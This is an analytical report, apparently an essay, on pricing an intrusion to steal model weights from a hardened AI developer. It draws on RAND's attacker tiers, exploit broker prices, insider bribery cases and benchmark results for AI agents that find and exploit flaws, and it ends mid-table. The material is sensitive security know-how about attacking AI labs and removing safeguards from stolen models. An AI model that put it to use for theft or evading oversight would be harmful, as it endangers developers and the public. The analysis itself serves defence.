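# Estimating the cost of an intrusion against a hardened AI developer from component prices

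## What a component estimate is, and the attacker tiers it is compared with

A component estimate is a dollar figure for what it would cost to break into a particular organisation and steal something. The estimator lists what an attacker would have to buy or supply, looks for a price for each item, and combines the prices into a total. Companies that train the most capable AI models are unusual subjects for such an estimate because much of their value is in the files that hold a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model.

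*Securing AI Model Weights*, by the American research organisation RAND (2024), explains why an attacker would want to steal a model's weights. Training reportedly cost OpenAI $78 million for GPT-4 and Google nearly $200 million for Gemini Ultra, while running a model of that generation cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a piece of a word). A thief who has the weights avoids the training cost and pays only to work out the model's architecture and run it. Sella Nevo, who led the RAND work, said in *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) that the thief also escapes the company's monitoring and can train away the refusals the company built in.

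### Why anyone would price an intrusion

Measuring security in money predates concern about AI models. Schechter (2002), in *Quantitatively Differentiating System Security*, complained that software buyers could not tell secure products from insecure ones. Vendors advertised lists of security features, rivals copied the lists, and every product was sold as the most secure. He proposed a single number instead, a system's "cost to break", which is the lowest expected cost for anyone to find and exploit a flaw in it. It is a minimum because attackers look for the cheapest way in, and an expected value because they also pay for attempts that fail.

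Schechter took the idea from cryptography. Cryptographers rate a cipher by what an adversary would spend to break it with the cheapest current equipment and the best known techniques, which lets the defender repeat the adversary's cost-benefit calculation. In his example, a system that nobody can break for less than $1,000 is strong enough to protect $100 from a thief who wants money. He added in a footnote that this holds only if the thief cannot spread the cost over ten or more thefts. An attack pays only if *n* × *v* is greater than *C*, where *C* is the cost to break the system, *v* is the value of one theft, and *n* is the number of thefts that the same preparation supports. Schechter and Smith's *How Much Security is Enough to Stop a Thief?* took up the problem in the footnote, asking how much security a packaged product needs when many organisations install it and a thief can use one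 flaw against all of them.

This test is hard to pass for model weights. If a stolen model is worth roughly what it cost to train, say $200 million, a defence that costs $10 million to defeat will not deter anyone who has $10 million and a use for the model. Training cost is a crude measure of its value. Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that his main worry is someone using a dangerous model to do something terrible, a harm that has no market price.

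Schechter proposed using rewards to measure cost to break. Suppose a firm pays an outsider $5,000 for a working attack on a rival's product. The rival product's cost to break is then at most $5,000, since a criminal could have bought the same attack for the same money. For its own product, the firm offers a standing reward for every new flaw, repairs each one, and waits until the reports stop. It can then claim that breaking the product costs at least as much as the reward. RSA, the encryption company, had already offered similar prizes of up to $200,000 for breaking the keys of its cryptosystem. Schechter presented the scheme at the first Workshop on the Economics of Information Security and argued that a vendor could keep measuring from the start of testing until the product's retirement. Three years later, Greenstadt, Malan and colleagues (2005), in *Economics of Software Security*, called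 the quantity "security strength" and distinguished it from security risk, which also depends on the number of potential adversaries. The same distinction applies to component estimates, because a company can't infer from an intrusion's high price how many people are prepared to pay it.

Posted rewards are more useful for pricing attacks on software products than attacks on companies. An intruder at an AI developer may need several flaws in products from different vendors, or may need none if an employee is willing to copy the files, and no posted reward shows what it would cost to recruit that employee. The estimator therefore has to build the figure from parts, using whatever price evidence exists for each.

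The itemised list helps a security team decide where to spend, which the total alone does not. Nevo described security to Rodriguez and Harris as roughly a weakest-link game, and RAND warns that extra investment against one category of attack does not make up for a gap in another. If an attack through software alone would cost $3 million and an attack through a bribed employee would cost $400,000, doubling the cost of the software attack gains the company nothing against an attacker who can choose between them, because its cost to break is still $400,000.

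### The four parts

Exploits have the most visible market of any component. An exploit is working code that takes advantage of a flaw in a program. The most valuable ones rely on zero-days, which are flaws that the vendor does not yet know of or has not yet fixed, so a company can install every update promptly and remain exposed. One exploit often does not give attackers the access they need, so they use several in sequence, called an exploit chain. RAND cites market prices between $10,000 and $2.5 million for an individual zero-day. Because that range is so wide, listing "one zero-day" as a component does little to narrow the estimate of the total cost.

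A human source is a person with legitimate access whom the attacker pays, pressures or places inside the company. The payment is only part of the expense, since the attacker also has to find and recruit the person, and may fail with others first.

Operators carry out the intrusion. They are usually people, though an AI agent can also be an operator, and the estimator must price their time whether the attacker pays wages, hires a contractor or buys computing power. The remaining part, infrastructure, covers the computers, accounts and network connections that the operators work through. An attacker may rent these for one operation or maintain them for years.

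An operation does not need a fixed quantity of each component, because components can replace one another. An employee with access to the weights may make exploits unnecessary, and skilled operators with enough time can find their own zero-days instead of buying them from a broker. A component estimate therefore gives the cost of one way of running the operation, and the cost of another way may be very different.

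### Five tiers of attacker

A total needs a comparison to be informative, and the usual benchmark in discussions of AI security is RAND's set of five "operational capacities", OC1 to OC5. Each describes an attacking operation by its people, time, money and starting position. RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry, AI companies and elsewhere, and defined the five capacities in consultation with experts.

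| Tier | People | Time | Budget for the operation | Infrastructure and access at the start | Typical cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | One person with some limited professional expertise in information security | Several days | Up to $1,000 | None | Hobbyist hackers; experienced hackers who attack at random |
| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | One person with broad ability in information security | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal infrastructure; no access to the target | Individual professional hackers; capable groups on low-priority jobs |
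| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Several months | Up to $1 million (an insider has much less) | Major attack infrastructure but no access; for an insider, significant access | Well-known criminal groups, well-resourced terrorist organisations, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people with experience in cybersecurity, human intelligence, physical operations and other fields | One year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure; state resources such as legal cover and the interception of communications | Many leading state-sponsored groups and foreign intelligence agencies |
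| OC5: top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | State-level infrastructure and access built up over decades; state resources as in OC4 | The handful of operations that the most capable states rank highest |

Each tier covers operations up to roughly the capability described in its row, and includes the capacities of the tiers below it. RAND regards the tiers as thresholds along a continuum, so the titles in the left-hand column are only illustrations.

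The tiers in the table classify operations, not actors. RAND estimates that the top cyber-capable nations can each mount more than 100 OC4 operations a year, and the same nations reserve OC5 operations for a few targets. In the interview with Rodriguez and Harris, Nevo compared this difference to the one between a country's army and its special operations units. Whether a developer could keep out a given state therefore depends partly on how much that state wants what the developer has.

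OC3 is unusual in combining a criminal group that has $1 million with a single employee who may have almost no money and no hacking skill but already works inside the building. RAND grouped them because robust defence against either takes a similar level of investment, even though the measures only partly overlap. Nevo used a calculation to explain to Rodriguez and Harris why insiders belong so high on the scale. In his example, a company gives 50 employees full read access to the weights and is 98 percent confident in each of them. If their decisions are independent, the chance that none of them leaks is 0.98 to the 50th power, or about 36 percent. An estimate that counts only what an outsider must buy will miss this case, because an insider's budget hardly matters.

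The accuracy of the estimate matters a good deal for outsiders, and the tiers' budget ceilings are unevenly spaced. They rise by a factor of 10 from OC1 to OC2, 100 to OC3, 10 to OC4 and 100 to OC5. An estimate of $100 million can be off by a factor of five in either direction and still fall between the ceilings of OC4 and OC5, but at $10 million, an error of even 20 percent can change which tier can afford the operation.

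RAND's definitions list people and money separately and don't specify whether the budget has to cover wages. If it does, an OC4 operation has $10 million for 100 people over a year, or $100,000 a person, with nothing left for exploits. If the state pays its staff from another account, all $10 million can go on purchases. The infrastructure in the table exists before the operation begins, so it is presumably outside the budget too. Brokers also don't quote prices for legal cover or for the ability to intercept a country's communications. An OC4 operation therefore has resources beyond what $10 million could buy, and a private group would not become OC4 by spending that much.

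RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) uses the same definitions of the five attacker tiers as the 2024 report, including their budgets. It applies them to a different asset, algorithmic insights, which are the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper to build. A thief with enough computing power, data and talent can apply a stolen insight to one model after another, though the insight alone does not give them a working model.

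Changing the asset changes what an attacker would have to pay for. Weights run to terabytes, which makes copying them easier to notice or prevent, but an important insight can leak in a conversation at a party. At a workshop Brass-Gershovich and colleagues held in May 2025, twenty specialists consistently ranked human intelligence (recruiting and manipulating people) as the top threat. A component estimate for insights would presumably rely on human sources far more than one for weights, even with the same company and attacker. The estimator therefore has to specify which asset is being stolen before pricing anything.

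### Five levels of defence

RAND pairs each tier of attacker with a security level of the same number.

| Level | What a system at this level should achieve | Independent security layers in RAND's benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Likely stops amateur attempts (OC1) | Not specified |
| SL2 | Likely stops most professional opportunistic efforts (OC2) | Not specified |
| SL3 | Likely stops cybercrime syndicates or insiders (OC3) | Two |
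| SL4 | Likely stops most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions (OC4) | Four |
| SL5 | Can plausibly claim to stop most top-priority operations by the top institutions (OC5) | Eight |

In these estimates, a hardened developer is an AI company whose defences go well beyond ordinary corporate practice, which on this scale means SL3 or higher. SL2 consists mainly of industry best practice, thoroughly applied, and its threat model excludes insiders. At SL3, the company has to assume that some attackers are already inside or have zero-days, so it builds its defences in depth.

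The table's wording is deliberately weaker towards the bottom. RAND judged in mid-2024 that SL5 was not yet achievable. Some of the necessary measures still had to be developed, and a company would probably need help from the national security community to put all of them in place. That judgement is now more than two years old. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, who use separate scales for weights and insights, wrote more mildly in 2026 that some measures at the two highest levels for insights might be out of reach without government assistance. They added that a company may reasonably aim for different levels on the two scales, such as level 4 for weights and level 2 for insights.

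Experts disagree sharply about the upper levels, though they agree about the lower ones. Some of the experts RAND consulted thought standard industry practice would keep out even the most capable states, while others thought no physically possible defense would. Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that the evidence clearly contradicts the first view and that the second is slightly too pessimistic, since states are known to have wanted some secrets and failed to get them. He saw "huge uncertainty" between those positions. A component estimate for a hardened developer falls in this uncertain range, where public examples are fewest.

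RAND set the attacker budgets in consultation with experts, had experts rate how feasible each of 38 kinds of attack would be for each tier, and assigned defensive measures to security levels largely based on those ratings. For outside attackers, it is reasonable to infer from the two tables that breaking an SL3 system costs more than $1 million and breaking an SL4 system more than $10 million, but RAND did not derive the levels this way. Its appendix gives prices as illustrations, such as the range for zero-days or a criminal phishing service that rents for $400 a month. RAND does not add them into a total for any operation, and it cautions that a state with existing tools pays much less for one more attack than the full cost would suggest.

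## The price of exploits

The upper end of RAND's range for one zero-day, $10,000 to $2.5 million, was already out of date when RAND published it in mid-2024. In April of that year, Crowdfense, which buys and resells exploits, had announced payments of up to $9 million (Paganini, *Crowdfense is offering a larger 30M USD exploit acquisition program*, 2024). *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* (2026), a compilation of price evidence, includes a $2.5 million offer for Android exploits from another broker, Zerodium. RAND's upper figure equals that offer, so it may never have been a price that anyone paid.

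The cost of an exploit can be estimated from list prices, which are what brokers advertise they will pay, and transaction prices, which are what buyers actually paid. List prices are easy to find, but transaction prices are rare and usually become public through a court case, a leak or a government disclosure. The best-documented transaction prices are far below the sums reported in headlines.

### What brokers advertise

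Brokers buy exploits from the people who write them and sell them to intelligence agencies, police forces and government contractors. They publish price lists to attract sellers, so the listed prices are what brokers pay for exploits. An attacker buying from a broker pays a different price. A sole customer has to cover the purchase price and the broker's margin, but if the broker sells the same exploit to five customers, each may pay less than the list price.

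Crowdfense lists its offers by target. Operation Zero, a broker based in Saint Petersburg, has instead advertised a range, raising its payouts for some mobile phone exploits to between $200,000 and $20 million in September 2023, according to Zetter Zero Day's *Former Trenchant Exec Sold Stolen Code to Russian Buyer* (2025). Advance Security Solutions, a newer broker in the United Arab Emirates, has also offered up to $20 million for smartphone exploits, according to the news site SC Media. In the table, a "zero-click" attack is one that needs no action by the victim.

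| Broker and date of offer | Target | List price |
|---|---|---|
| Operation Zero, September 2023 | Some mobile phone exploits | $200,000 to $20 million |
| Crowdfense, April 2024 | Zero-click chain delivered by text message | $7 million to $9 million |
| Crowdfense, April 2024 | Zero-click chain for iPhones | $5 million to $7 million |
| Crowdfense, April 2024 | Zero-click chain for Android phones | $5 million |
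| Crowdfense, April 2024 | Chain for the Safari browser | $2.5 million to $3.5 million |
| Crowdfense, April 2024 | Chain for the Chrome browser | $2 million to $3 million |
| Crowdfense, April 2024 | Single exploits for Safari or Chrome | $200,000 to $400,000 |
| Advance Security Solutions, founded 2025 | Smartphones | Up to $20 million |

The two offers of $20 million are not independent evidence of the market price. The trade publication SecurityWeek reported in February 2026, when the US Treasury sanctioned both companies, that Azizjon Mamashoyev had worked with Operation Zero before he set up Advance Security Solutions. The Treasury's sanctions listing gives 2025 as the year Advance Security Solutions was founded. Mamashoyev may have matched the figure Operation Zero was already advertising.

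People in the business disagree about whether Operation Zero's $20 million offer reflects market prices. Sergey Zelenyuk, who runs the company, said that Zerodium and Crowdfense were probably paying more than their public lists showed because they had not updated them, according to SecurityWeek. An expert quoted in CPO Magazine called $20 million "an irrationally high offer" for a complete mobile chain and complained that the range was too broad. Zelenyuk had an obvious interest in presenting his own offer as normal. A high maximum also attracts sellers and costs a broker nothing until someone delivers a qualifying exploit.

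List prices have risen, though their level is less clear. Crowdfense offered $3 million for a zero-click exploit against either major phone system in 2019 and $5 million to $7 million for one against the iPhone in 2024. Paganini attributes the rise to better product security, which has made usable flaws harder to find. Apple has also raised its maximum rewards for people who report flaws, from $1 million to $2 million for a zero-click chain and from $250,000 to $1 million for a one-click attack. Its base reward for a zero-click chain is still less than half of what Crowdfense offers.

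### What the money buys

Much of the spread in these prices comes from the difference between a single exploit and a chain. Browsers confine an attacker's code to a sandbox, a compartment with few permissions, so the attacker needs a second exploit to get out. Crowdfense offers $200,000 for a Chrome exploit that stays inside the sandbox and $200,000 for one that escapes it, but its price for a Chrome chain starts at $2 million. For Safari, the separate parts total $500,000 to $600,000, and the chain starts at $2.5 million.

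The parts do not match the chains exactly, because Crowdfense defines its browser chains as including an exploit that raises the attacker's privileges on the machine, not a sandbox escape. A gap of four times or more is still too large to ignore. A buyer who acquires two exploits separately has to make them work together, and may find that they apply to different versions of the product. Adding up single-exploit prices will therefore probably underestimate the cost of a chain. Crowdfense says that it prices partial chains case by case and in proportion, which suggests that a part can be worth more than its listed price if it supplies what the broker is missing.

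The conditions of an offer matter as much as the product. In July 2021 Zerodium offered up to $100,000 for exploits against vCenter Server, the VMware program companies use to manage their virtual machines. The exploit had to work without a login on recent versions in their default configuration (Paganini 2021, *Exploit broker Zerodium is looking for VMware vCenter Server exploits*). An exploit that required a login would not have qualified, although it might have been just as useful to an attacker who already had one.

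Buyers also differ in what they want besides the code. In *What Is a Bug Worth?*, Casey Ellis (2026) argues that a flaw has no intrinsic price and is worth only the payoff its holder can expect from it. Ellis draws on talks by Mark Dowd, a veteran exploit researcher, to describe a market in which government buyers pay the highest individual prices and in return require exclusivity, continued maintenance and limits on the countries to which the seller may sell. A vendor's reward programme pays less but requires no maintenance, since the vendor intends to fix the flaw. Dowd regards an exploit that nobody can maintain as an asset that loses value over time.

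Maintenance adds to the cost of an exploit because any software update may stop it from working, whether or not the vendor knew about the flaw. Sellers can sometimes adapt the code, and buyers pay them to do it. Buyers also spread the payment over time, so that an exploit that stops working early costs them less. The total in a contract is then a maximum. If *U* is the payment on delivery, *K* is each later instalment, and *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the chances that the exploit still works when the two instalments fall due, the buyer should expect to pay *U* + *s*₁*K* + *s*₂*K*. With $300,000 on delivery, two instalments of $100,000, and survival chances of 80 and 64 percent, a $500,000 contract costs the buyer $444,000 on average. The payment schedule comes from a real contract, but the survival chances are invented.

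### The Williams contracts

*Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* ranks price evidence by reliability. It rates leaked documents and government disclosures "high" and puts brokers' price lists and sellers' asking prices on criminal forums near the bottom, counting them only as offers or listings. But much of the highly rated evidence doesn't show the price of an individual exploit. The compilation includes a €960,000 invoice from the Italian company Hacking Team to Sudan and a total of $61 million that Mexico paid to the Israeli company NSO Group. Both companies sold spyware systems that bundled exploits with other software and services. The closest thing to a price for one capability is the $900,000 that the Australian firm Azimuth received for getting into an iPhone in the San Bernardino terrorism case.

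Azimuth later became part of Trenchant, a subsidiary of the US defence contractor L3Harris. A theft from Trenchant has produced unusually detailed evidence of what a broker pays. Peter Williams, an Australian who became Trenchant's general manager in 2024, pleaded guilty in October 2025 to two counts of stealing trade secrets. The first count in the Justice Department's *Criminal Information* (2025) covers seven trade secrets. Williams admitted to stealing eight exploit components in total, which Trenchant meant to sell only to the US government and selected allies. Zetter Zero Day's *Trenchant Exec Who Sold His Employer's Zero-Day Exploits to Russian Buyer Sentenced* reported that the Treasury later confirmed the buyer was Operation Zero.

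Williams signed a separate contract for each of the eight tools, and court papers give three of the prices. In April 2022 he agreed to sell the first for about $240,000, with further payments if it worked and if he kept it working. In December 2023 he signed a contract for $2 million. In June 2025 he signed another for $500,000, with $300,000 in one payment and two later instalments of $100,000. One contract also included at least three months of support at $10,000 a month. In total he was to receive a little over $4 million, according to Zetter Zero Day, which averages about $500,000 per component. If the three known prices account for $2.74 million of that, the other five components averaged about $250,000.

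He received much less than the contracts promised. The U.S. Attorney's Office's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months* puts the figure at $1.3 million, about a third of the promised total, or roughly $160,000 a component. Zetter Zero Day noted that the court papers mention upfront payments "in excess of" $1.3 million, so he may have received somewhat more.

Brokers' lists can reflect the prices they agree to pay. Prosecutors noted that the price in the $2 million contract was consistent with what the buyer, Operation Zero, had publicly advertised three months earlier. The gap between the promised and received totals must come largely from the later payments, which depended on the code continuing to work. Part of the gap is also unrelated to the market, because FBI agents confronted Williams in August 2025, before the last instalment of the June contract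 was due in September.

Several features of the case probably pushed Williams's prices down. The tools were components, so some may have been only parts of chains, and the court papers do not identify the products they attacked. Williams had not paid to develop them, so he could profit at almost any price, and he could not realistically sue a buyer who failed to pay. Zetter Zero Day's *Trenchant Exec Who Sold Zero Days to Russian Buyer Ordered to Pay* reported that his lawyer told the court Williams had sold only the products he considered least likely to cause harm. If that is true, the prices come from the less dangerous part of Trenchant's stock. A lawful company that develops exploits and has to recover the cost of salaries would ask for more.

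The Justice Department's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months* put the employer's loss at $35 million, almost nine times what the contracts promised. An FBI official quoted in the department's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Pleads Guilty* treated the same number as the value of the goods, referring to "$35 million of cyber trade secrets". The number apparently came from Williams, who told the FBI that just two of the tools had cost Trenchant about that much. The court ordered him to pay $10 million to Trenchant and its parent company, on top of $1.3 million in restitution under his plea agreement.

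No single figure here is right for "exploit" in every component estimate. The $4 million is what a broker promised for eight stolen components. An attacker who buys from the broker pays a resale price that nobody has published. The $35 million, if accurate, is closer to the revenue a legitimate supplier expected from many customers over several years, so no one customer would have to pay all of it. For an attacker who buys tools one at a time, the most useful starting point is the contract prices plus an allowance for the broker's margin.

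The case also suggests that buyers may not get the exclusivity they pay for. Williams discovered that a South Korean broker was using code he had sold to Operation Zero, and he later sold Operation Zero at least one more tool. The US government says the company resold some of the tools to at least one unauthorised user. Each extra user makes it more likely that someone will notice the exploit and the vendor will fix the flaw, so an exploit bought from such a broker may stay useful for less time than its price implies.

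### The software an AI developer depends on

Crowdfense extended its programme to enterprise software in 2024, but all ten items on its published high-demand list are for phones, browsers or text messages. This is presumably because brokers' customers include many agencies that want to read particular people's messages, and an exploit for one phone model works against anyone who carries it.

These prices matter to an AI developer because its employees use phones and browsers. But the model weights are on servers, which run virtual machines, containers (packages that isolate one program from others on the same computer), and software for training models and serving them to users. RAND assumes that a commercial developer must keep its models available online almost all the time, which limits how far it can isolate them. Some of the software on these servers therefore has to accept requests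 from outside.

Contest prizes are the best public evidence for this category. The Zero Day Initiative, run by the security company Trend Micro, pays contestants at its Pwn2Own events to break into named products, then passes the flaws to the vendors to fix. The rules for its May 2026 contest listed several kinds of software that an AI company might use.

| Category | Range of prizes |
|---|---|
| Virtual machine software | $50,000 to $250,000 |
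| Email, file-sharing and remote-access servers | $100,000 to $200,000 |
| Container software | $60,000 to $100,000 |
| Coding agents (AI systems that write and run code) | $30,000 to $40,000 |
| Software for running models locally | $40,000 |
| NVIDIA software for training and serving models | $20,000 to $40,000 |
| Databases used with AI systems | $20,000 to $40,000 |
| For comparison: Chrome with a sandbox escape | $175,000 |

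Prizes for the AI-specific products are the lowest in this table, at no more than a quarter of the top Chrome prize. This could mean that their flaws are easier to find, since the products are young and have had less scrutiny than browsers, or only that the sponsor expected smaller prizes to attract entrants. A contest prize buys less than a broker's payment does. The flaw must be new and the attack must work within ten minutes on one of three attempts, but the winner does not have to maintain the exploit, and the vendor learns about the flaw soon afterwards. Contestants also compete for publicity, which has no value to a buyer who wants secrecy.

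One could try to estimate broker prices from prizes. Crowdfense offers about 11 to 17 times the top Chrome prize for a Chrome chain. For Safari, the range is 14 to 20 times the top prize. Applying multiples of 11 to 20 to a $40,000 prize would give a price of $440,000 to $800,000 for an exploit against model-serving software.

Another comparison suggests a multiple close to one. In May 2026 a seller on a criminal forum was asking $200,000 for an exploit against Microsoft's Exchange email server, according to Positive Technologies' *10 zero-day exploits and attack tools listed for sale* (2026). The contest prize for Exchange that month was also $200,000. This is weak evidence, because nobody had verified that the exploit worked and the seller may never find a buyer at that price, but it suggests that a multiple derived from browsers may not apply to business servers. A reasonable range for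 the serving software would then be $40,000 to $800,000, a factor of 20, and there is little basis for choosing a point within it.

Other parts of a developer's systems lack even a contest prize. The ten categories in the May contest do not include the identity services that check who may log in, or the systems through which a cloud provider manages its customers' machines. Software that a developer writes for its own use has no market price, since only someone attacking that company would want an exploit for it. The attacker has to commission the research or do it internally, and that expense belongs with operator time. An estimate that uses phone and browser exploit prices for these parts could be too high or too low, because the actual prices are unknown.

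### What AI changes

AI agents that search for flaws give an attacker an alternative to buying exploits, and their cost could eventually cap what anyone will pay a broker. *BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) provides an early measurement of such agents in dollars. It uses 25 open-source systems containing 40 known flaws, for which organisations had paid outside researchers between $10 and $30,485 each. In each task, an agent had to find a flaw without being told where it was and write an exploit for it, write an exploit for a flaw described to it, or repair a described flaw.

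The researchers checked the first task by running the agent's exploit against both the current code and repaired versions. If an attack succeeded on the current version but failed on a repaired one, it had evidently used the flaw that the repair removed. Of the eight agents tested, with up to three attempts per task, OpenAI's Codex CLI with the o3 model was the best at finding flaws, succeeding on five of the 40 tasks (12.5 percent). The original rewards for those five flaws totaled $3,720, about $740 each. An agent using Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the best at writing exploits for described flaws, succeeding on 67.5 percent of the tasks.

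These dollar figures measure what companies had paid people for similar work, not what it cost to run the agents. They are much closer to vendor rewards than to broker prices. The five successful findings together were worth about an eighth of the largest reward in the set. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so current models should score higher.

In these tests, finding the flaw was much harder for the agents than exploiting it. This might not be true of the exploits that brokers sell. In the example Zhang and colleagues describe at length, a platform for AI developers let one customer delete another's project because the code didn't check permissions. Once an agent knows about such a flaw, exploiting it takes little more than logging in and sending the request. A browser chain, however, needs several exploits to defeat successive defences, and a buyer will want it to work almost every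 time.

The difference matters for cost. Let *s* be the average cost of finding one flaw, *d* the cost of trying to turn it into a dependable exploit, and *q* the share of those attempts that succeed. The expected cost of one dependable exploit is (*s* + *d*) / *q*. Suppose that finding a flaw costs $5,000, each attempt to exploit it costs $500, and half the attempts succeed. The expected cost is then $11,000. If AI cuts the cost of finding flaws by 90 percent, it falls to $2,000.

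Now suppose that development costs $50,000 and only one attempt in ten succeeds, as might happen with a difficult target. The exploit then costs $550,000, and the same 90 percent cut in the cost of finding flaws reduces it only to $505,000. These inputs are invented, but they show why a low compute cost per discovered flaw is a poor guide to the price of a working chain. To reduce that price substantially, AI would also have to do the development work or raise the share of flaws that lead to a usable exploit. The exploit task in BountyBench is some evidence that agents can do part of this work, but those agents had the source code and worked in a test environment where nobody was trying to detect them.

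Defenders can use the same agents. Codex CLI repaired 90 percent of the described flaws with either o3 or o4-mini, but wrote working exploits for only 47.5 percent and 32.5 percent respectively. Anthropic's Claude Code repaired 87.5 percent and exploited 57.5 percent. The custom agents, which issued commands directly instead of using specialised coding tools, had repair and exploit rates that were closer together. A defender must still find a flaw before repairing it, and the agents were as weak at finding flaws for defenders as for attackers. The defender must also test the repair and install it on every affected machine, while an attacker needs only one machine without it.

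AI could raise or lower broker prices. Cheaper discovery gives sellers more flaws to offer, which should lower prices. If vendors use AI to find and repair flaws faster, the remaining ones become scarcer and exploits stop working sooner, which should raise the price of a dependable exploit. Ellis expects AI to change the timing for both attackers and defenders. The second effect has a precedent in phone exploits, whose prices rose between 2019 and 2024 because defences improved. The Operation Zero and Crowdfense price lists date from 2023 and 2024, too early to reflect the models of 2026.

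AI may reduce an attacker's costs first for the software with the thinnest exploit market. Several of the model-serving programs in the May 2026 contest are open source, so an attacker's agent can read their code, as the agents in BountyBench could read their targets' code. The vendors and the developers who use these programs can search the same code for vulnerabilities. A developer's own agents can also read the source code of its internal software, but an outsider's agents cannot unless the attacker has stolen it or has help from an insider.

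## The price of human sources

No broker publishes prices for insiders, so the evidence comes from court papers, company statements and lawsuits. Much of it concerns people who handed over customer data. Peter Williams, whose contracts supplied three exploit prices, also belongs in the table because he was an insider at Trenchant.

| Date | Payer | Insider's position | Sum | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
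| 2014–2015 | Saudi official | Media partnerships manager at Twitter | A watch worth $42,000 and at least $200,000 in cash | Conviction in 2022 and a 42-month sentence; case back in the appeals court since June 2026 |
| 2020 | Criminal group | Tesla employee in Nevada | Promise of $500,000, later $1 million; no money changed hands | Employee reported the offer; recruiter pleaded guilty |
| 2022–2025 | Operation Zero | Peter Williams of Trenchant, general manager from 2024 | Contracts for a little over $4 million; receipts of about $1.3 million | 87-month sentence |
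| From September 2024 | Criminals planning to impersonate Coinbase | Customer-support contractors in India | Allegedly $200 per customer record | Dismissals and at least one arrest |

### Payments and offers

Ahmad Abouammo managed Twitter's media partnerships in the Middle East and North Africa. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Twitter Employee Sentenced to 42 Months in Federal Prison*, a Saudi official gave him a luxury watch in London in December 2014, which Abouammo valued at $42,000 when he tried to sell it online. After receiving the watch, he repeatedly looked up private information about Twitter accounts, at least one of which belonged to an influential critic of the Saudi royal family. The official sent him $100,000 in February 2015 and, shortly after Abouammo left Twitter, another $100,000 with an apology for the delay.

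The total paid to Abouammo is still uncertain, even after a two-week trial. The judge ordered him to forfeit $242,000 for the watch and the cash, but *SCOTUS* (2026), a summary of the Supreme Court's ruling in his case, puts the wire transfers alone at $300,000. His sentence is not final either. Bloomberg's *Supreme Court to Hear Ex-Twitter Employee's Saudi Spying Case* reported that the appeals court had upheld the conviction but told the trial judge to reconsider the sentence. The U.S. Supreme Court then reversed the appeals court's judgment in *Ahmad Abouammo v. United States* (2026). The ruling concerned where prosecutors had to try him for falsifying a document, not whether he took the money.

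The Coinbase case involved much more junior people. The cryptocurrency exchange said in a statement, quoted in Security Affairs' *Coinbase disclosed a data breach after an extortion attempt*, that criminals had persuaded a small group of overseas support agents with cash offers to copy customer data. The criminals demanded $20 million to cover up the theft, and Coinbase refused. Its chief security officer told Fortune (2025) that all the agents worked in India and that the company had fired them immediately.

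Coinbase's statement gave no price for the bribes. The $200 figure comes from a civil complaint that connects the breach to an employee of TaskUs, a Texas company that supplies customer-support staff to technology firms. Infosecurity Magazine's *TaskUs Employees Behind Coinbase Breach, US Court Filing Alleges* reported the allegation that she sold records for $200 each, copied up to 200 a day, and had data on more than 10,000 customers on her device. Payment for all of it would have come to over $2 million, and as much as $40,000 for a single day. Those sums are surprising for a job that companies outsource to "cheap labor markets" (Fortune, 2025), so the buyers may have paid for only some of the records, or the price may be wrong. A price per record would also be hard to apply to model weights, since a small part of a model is of little use without the rest.

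The Tesla offer was for access to a company's network, which is closer to what an intruder at an AI developer would want. SecurityWeek's *Russian to be Deported After Failed Tesla Ransomware Plot* named the company, and the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Egor Igorevich Kriuchkov* (2020), an FBI agent's sworn complaint, describes the recruiter's budget in unusual detail. In August 2020 Egor Kriuchkov, a Russian on a tourist visa, told the employee that his group would pay $500,000 for help putting malicious software on the network, so that the group could steal data and demand a ransom. Kriuchkov said he would also receive $500,000, the software would cost $250,000, and the group hoped to collect $4 million. When the group agreed to pay the employee $1 million, it cut Kriuchkov's fee to $250,000. Doubling the employee's payment therefore raised the planned spending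 by only a fifth, from $1.25 million to $1.5 million.

The $1 million is weak evidence of what it costs to recruit someone. The employee had already reported the offer when he asked for the larger sum, and the FBI was recording the conversation. The figure is more like a broker's list price than a transaction price, since it shows what the group was willing to promise but not what this employee would have accepted. According to the complaint, he cooperated with the FBI out of patriotism and a sense of obligation to his employer, and asked for no payment. Kriuchkov also had a reason to exaggerate. He told the employee that the group had never offered an insider so much and that it never paid in advance. The group eventually agreed to an advance of $8,500 to $11,000, then postponed the transfer.

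The expected ransom also limited what Kriuchkov's group could afford, since a gang that hopes for $4 million will not pay an insider $5 million. A state that wants a model for its own use has no such limit, so criminal offers may be a poor guide to what it would pay.

### What recruitment costs beyond the bribe

A recruiter has to find someone who has the right access and might be willing, get to know them, and make the offer without being sure they will accept. Kriuchkov had an easier start than most because he had met the employee in 2016 and got his number from a mutual acquaintance. He still spent about five weeks on this one candidate, who then reported him. In that time he flew in from Russia, travelled repeatedly between California and Nevada, and paid for group outings to a lake and a swimming spot.

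Someone who agrees to help may also fail to deliver. Kriuchkov said one of the group's earlier projects had failed because of the insider. In the Coinbase case, TaskUs said criminals had recruited two of its workers as part of a coordinated campaign that also affected other companies serving Coinbase. The criminals may therefore have approached many people to recruit a few.

The expected cost of one working source is *c*/*p* + *B*, where *c* is the average cost of an approach, *p* is the share of approaches that succeed, and *B* is the payment to the person who agrees. Suppose each approach costs $50,000 in staff time, one in twenty succeeds, and the payment is $100,000. The attacker needs twenty approaches on average, which cost $1 million, so the expected total is $1.1 million. These inputs are invented, because intelligence services and criminal groups do not publish their success rates.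 The next table shows how much the total depends on them.

| Share of approaches that succeed | Total cost with a $100,000 bribe | Total cost with a $1 million bribe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 5 | $350,000 | $1.25 million |
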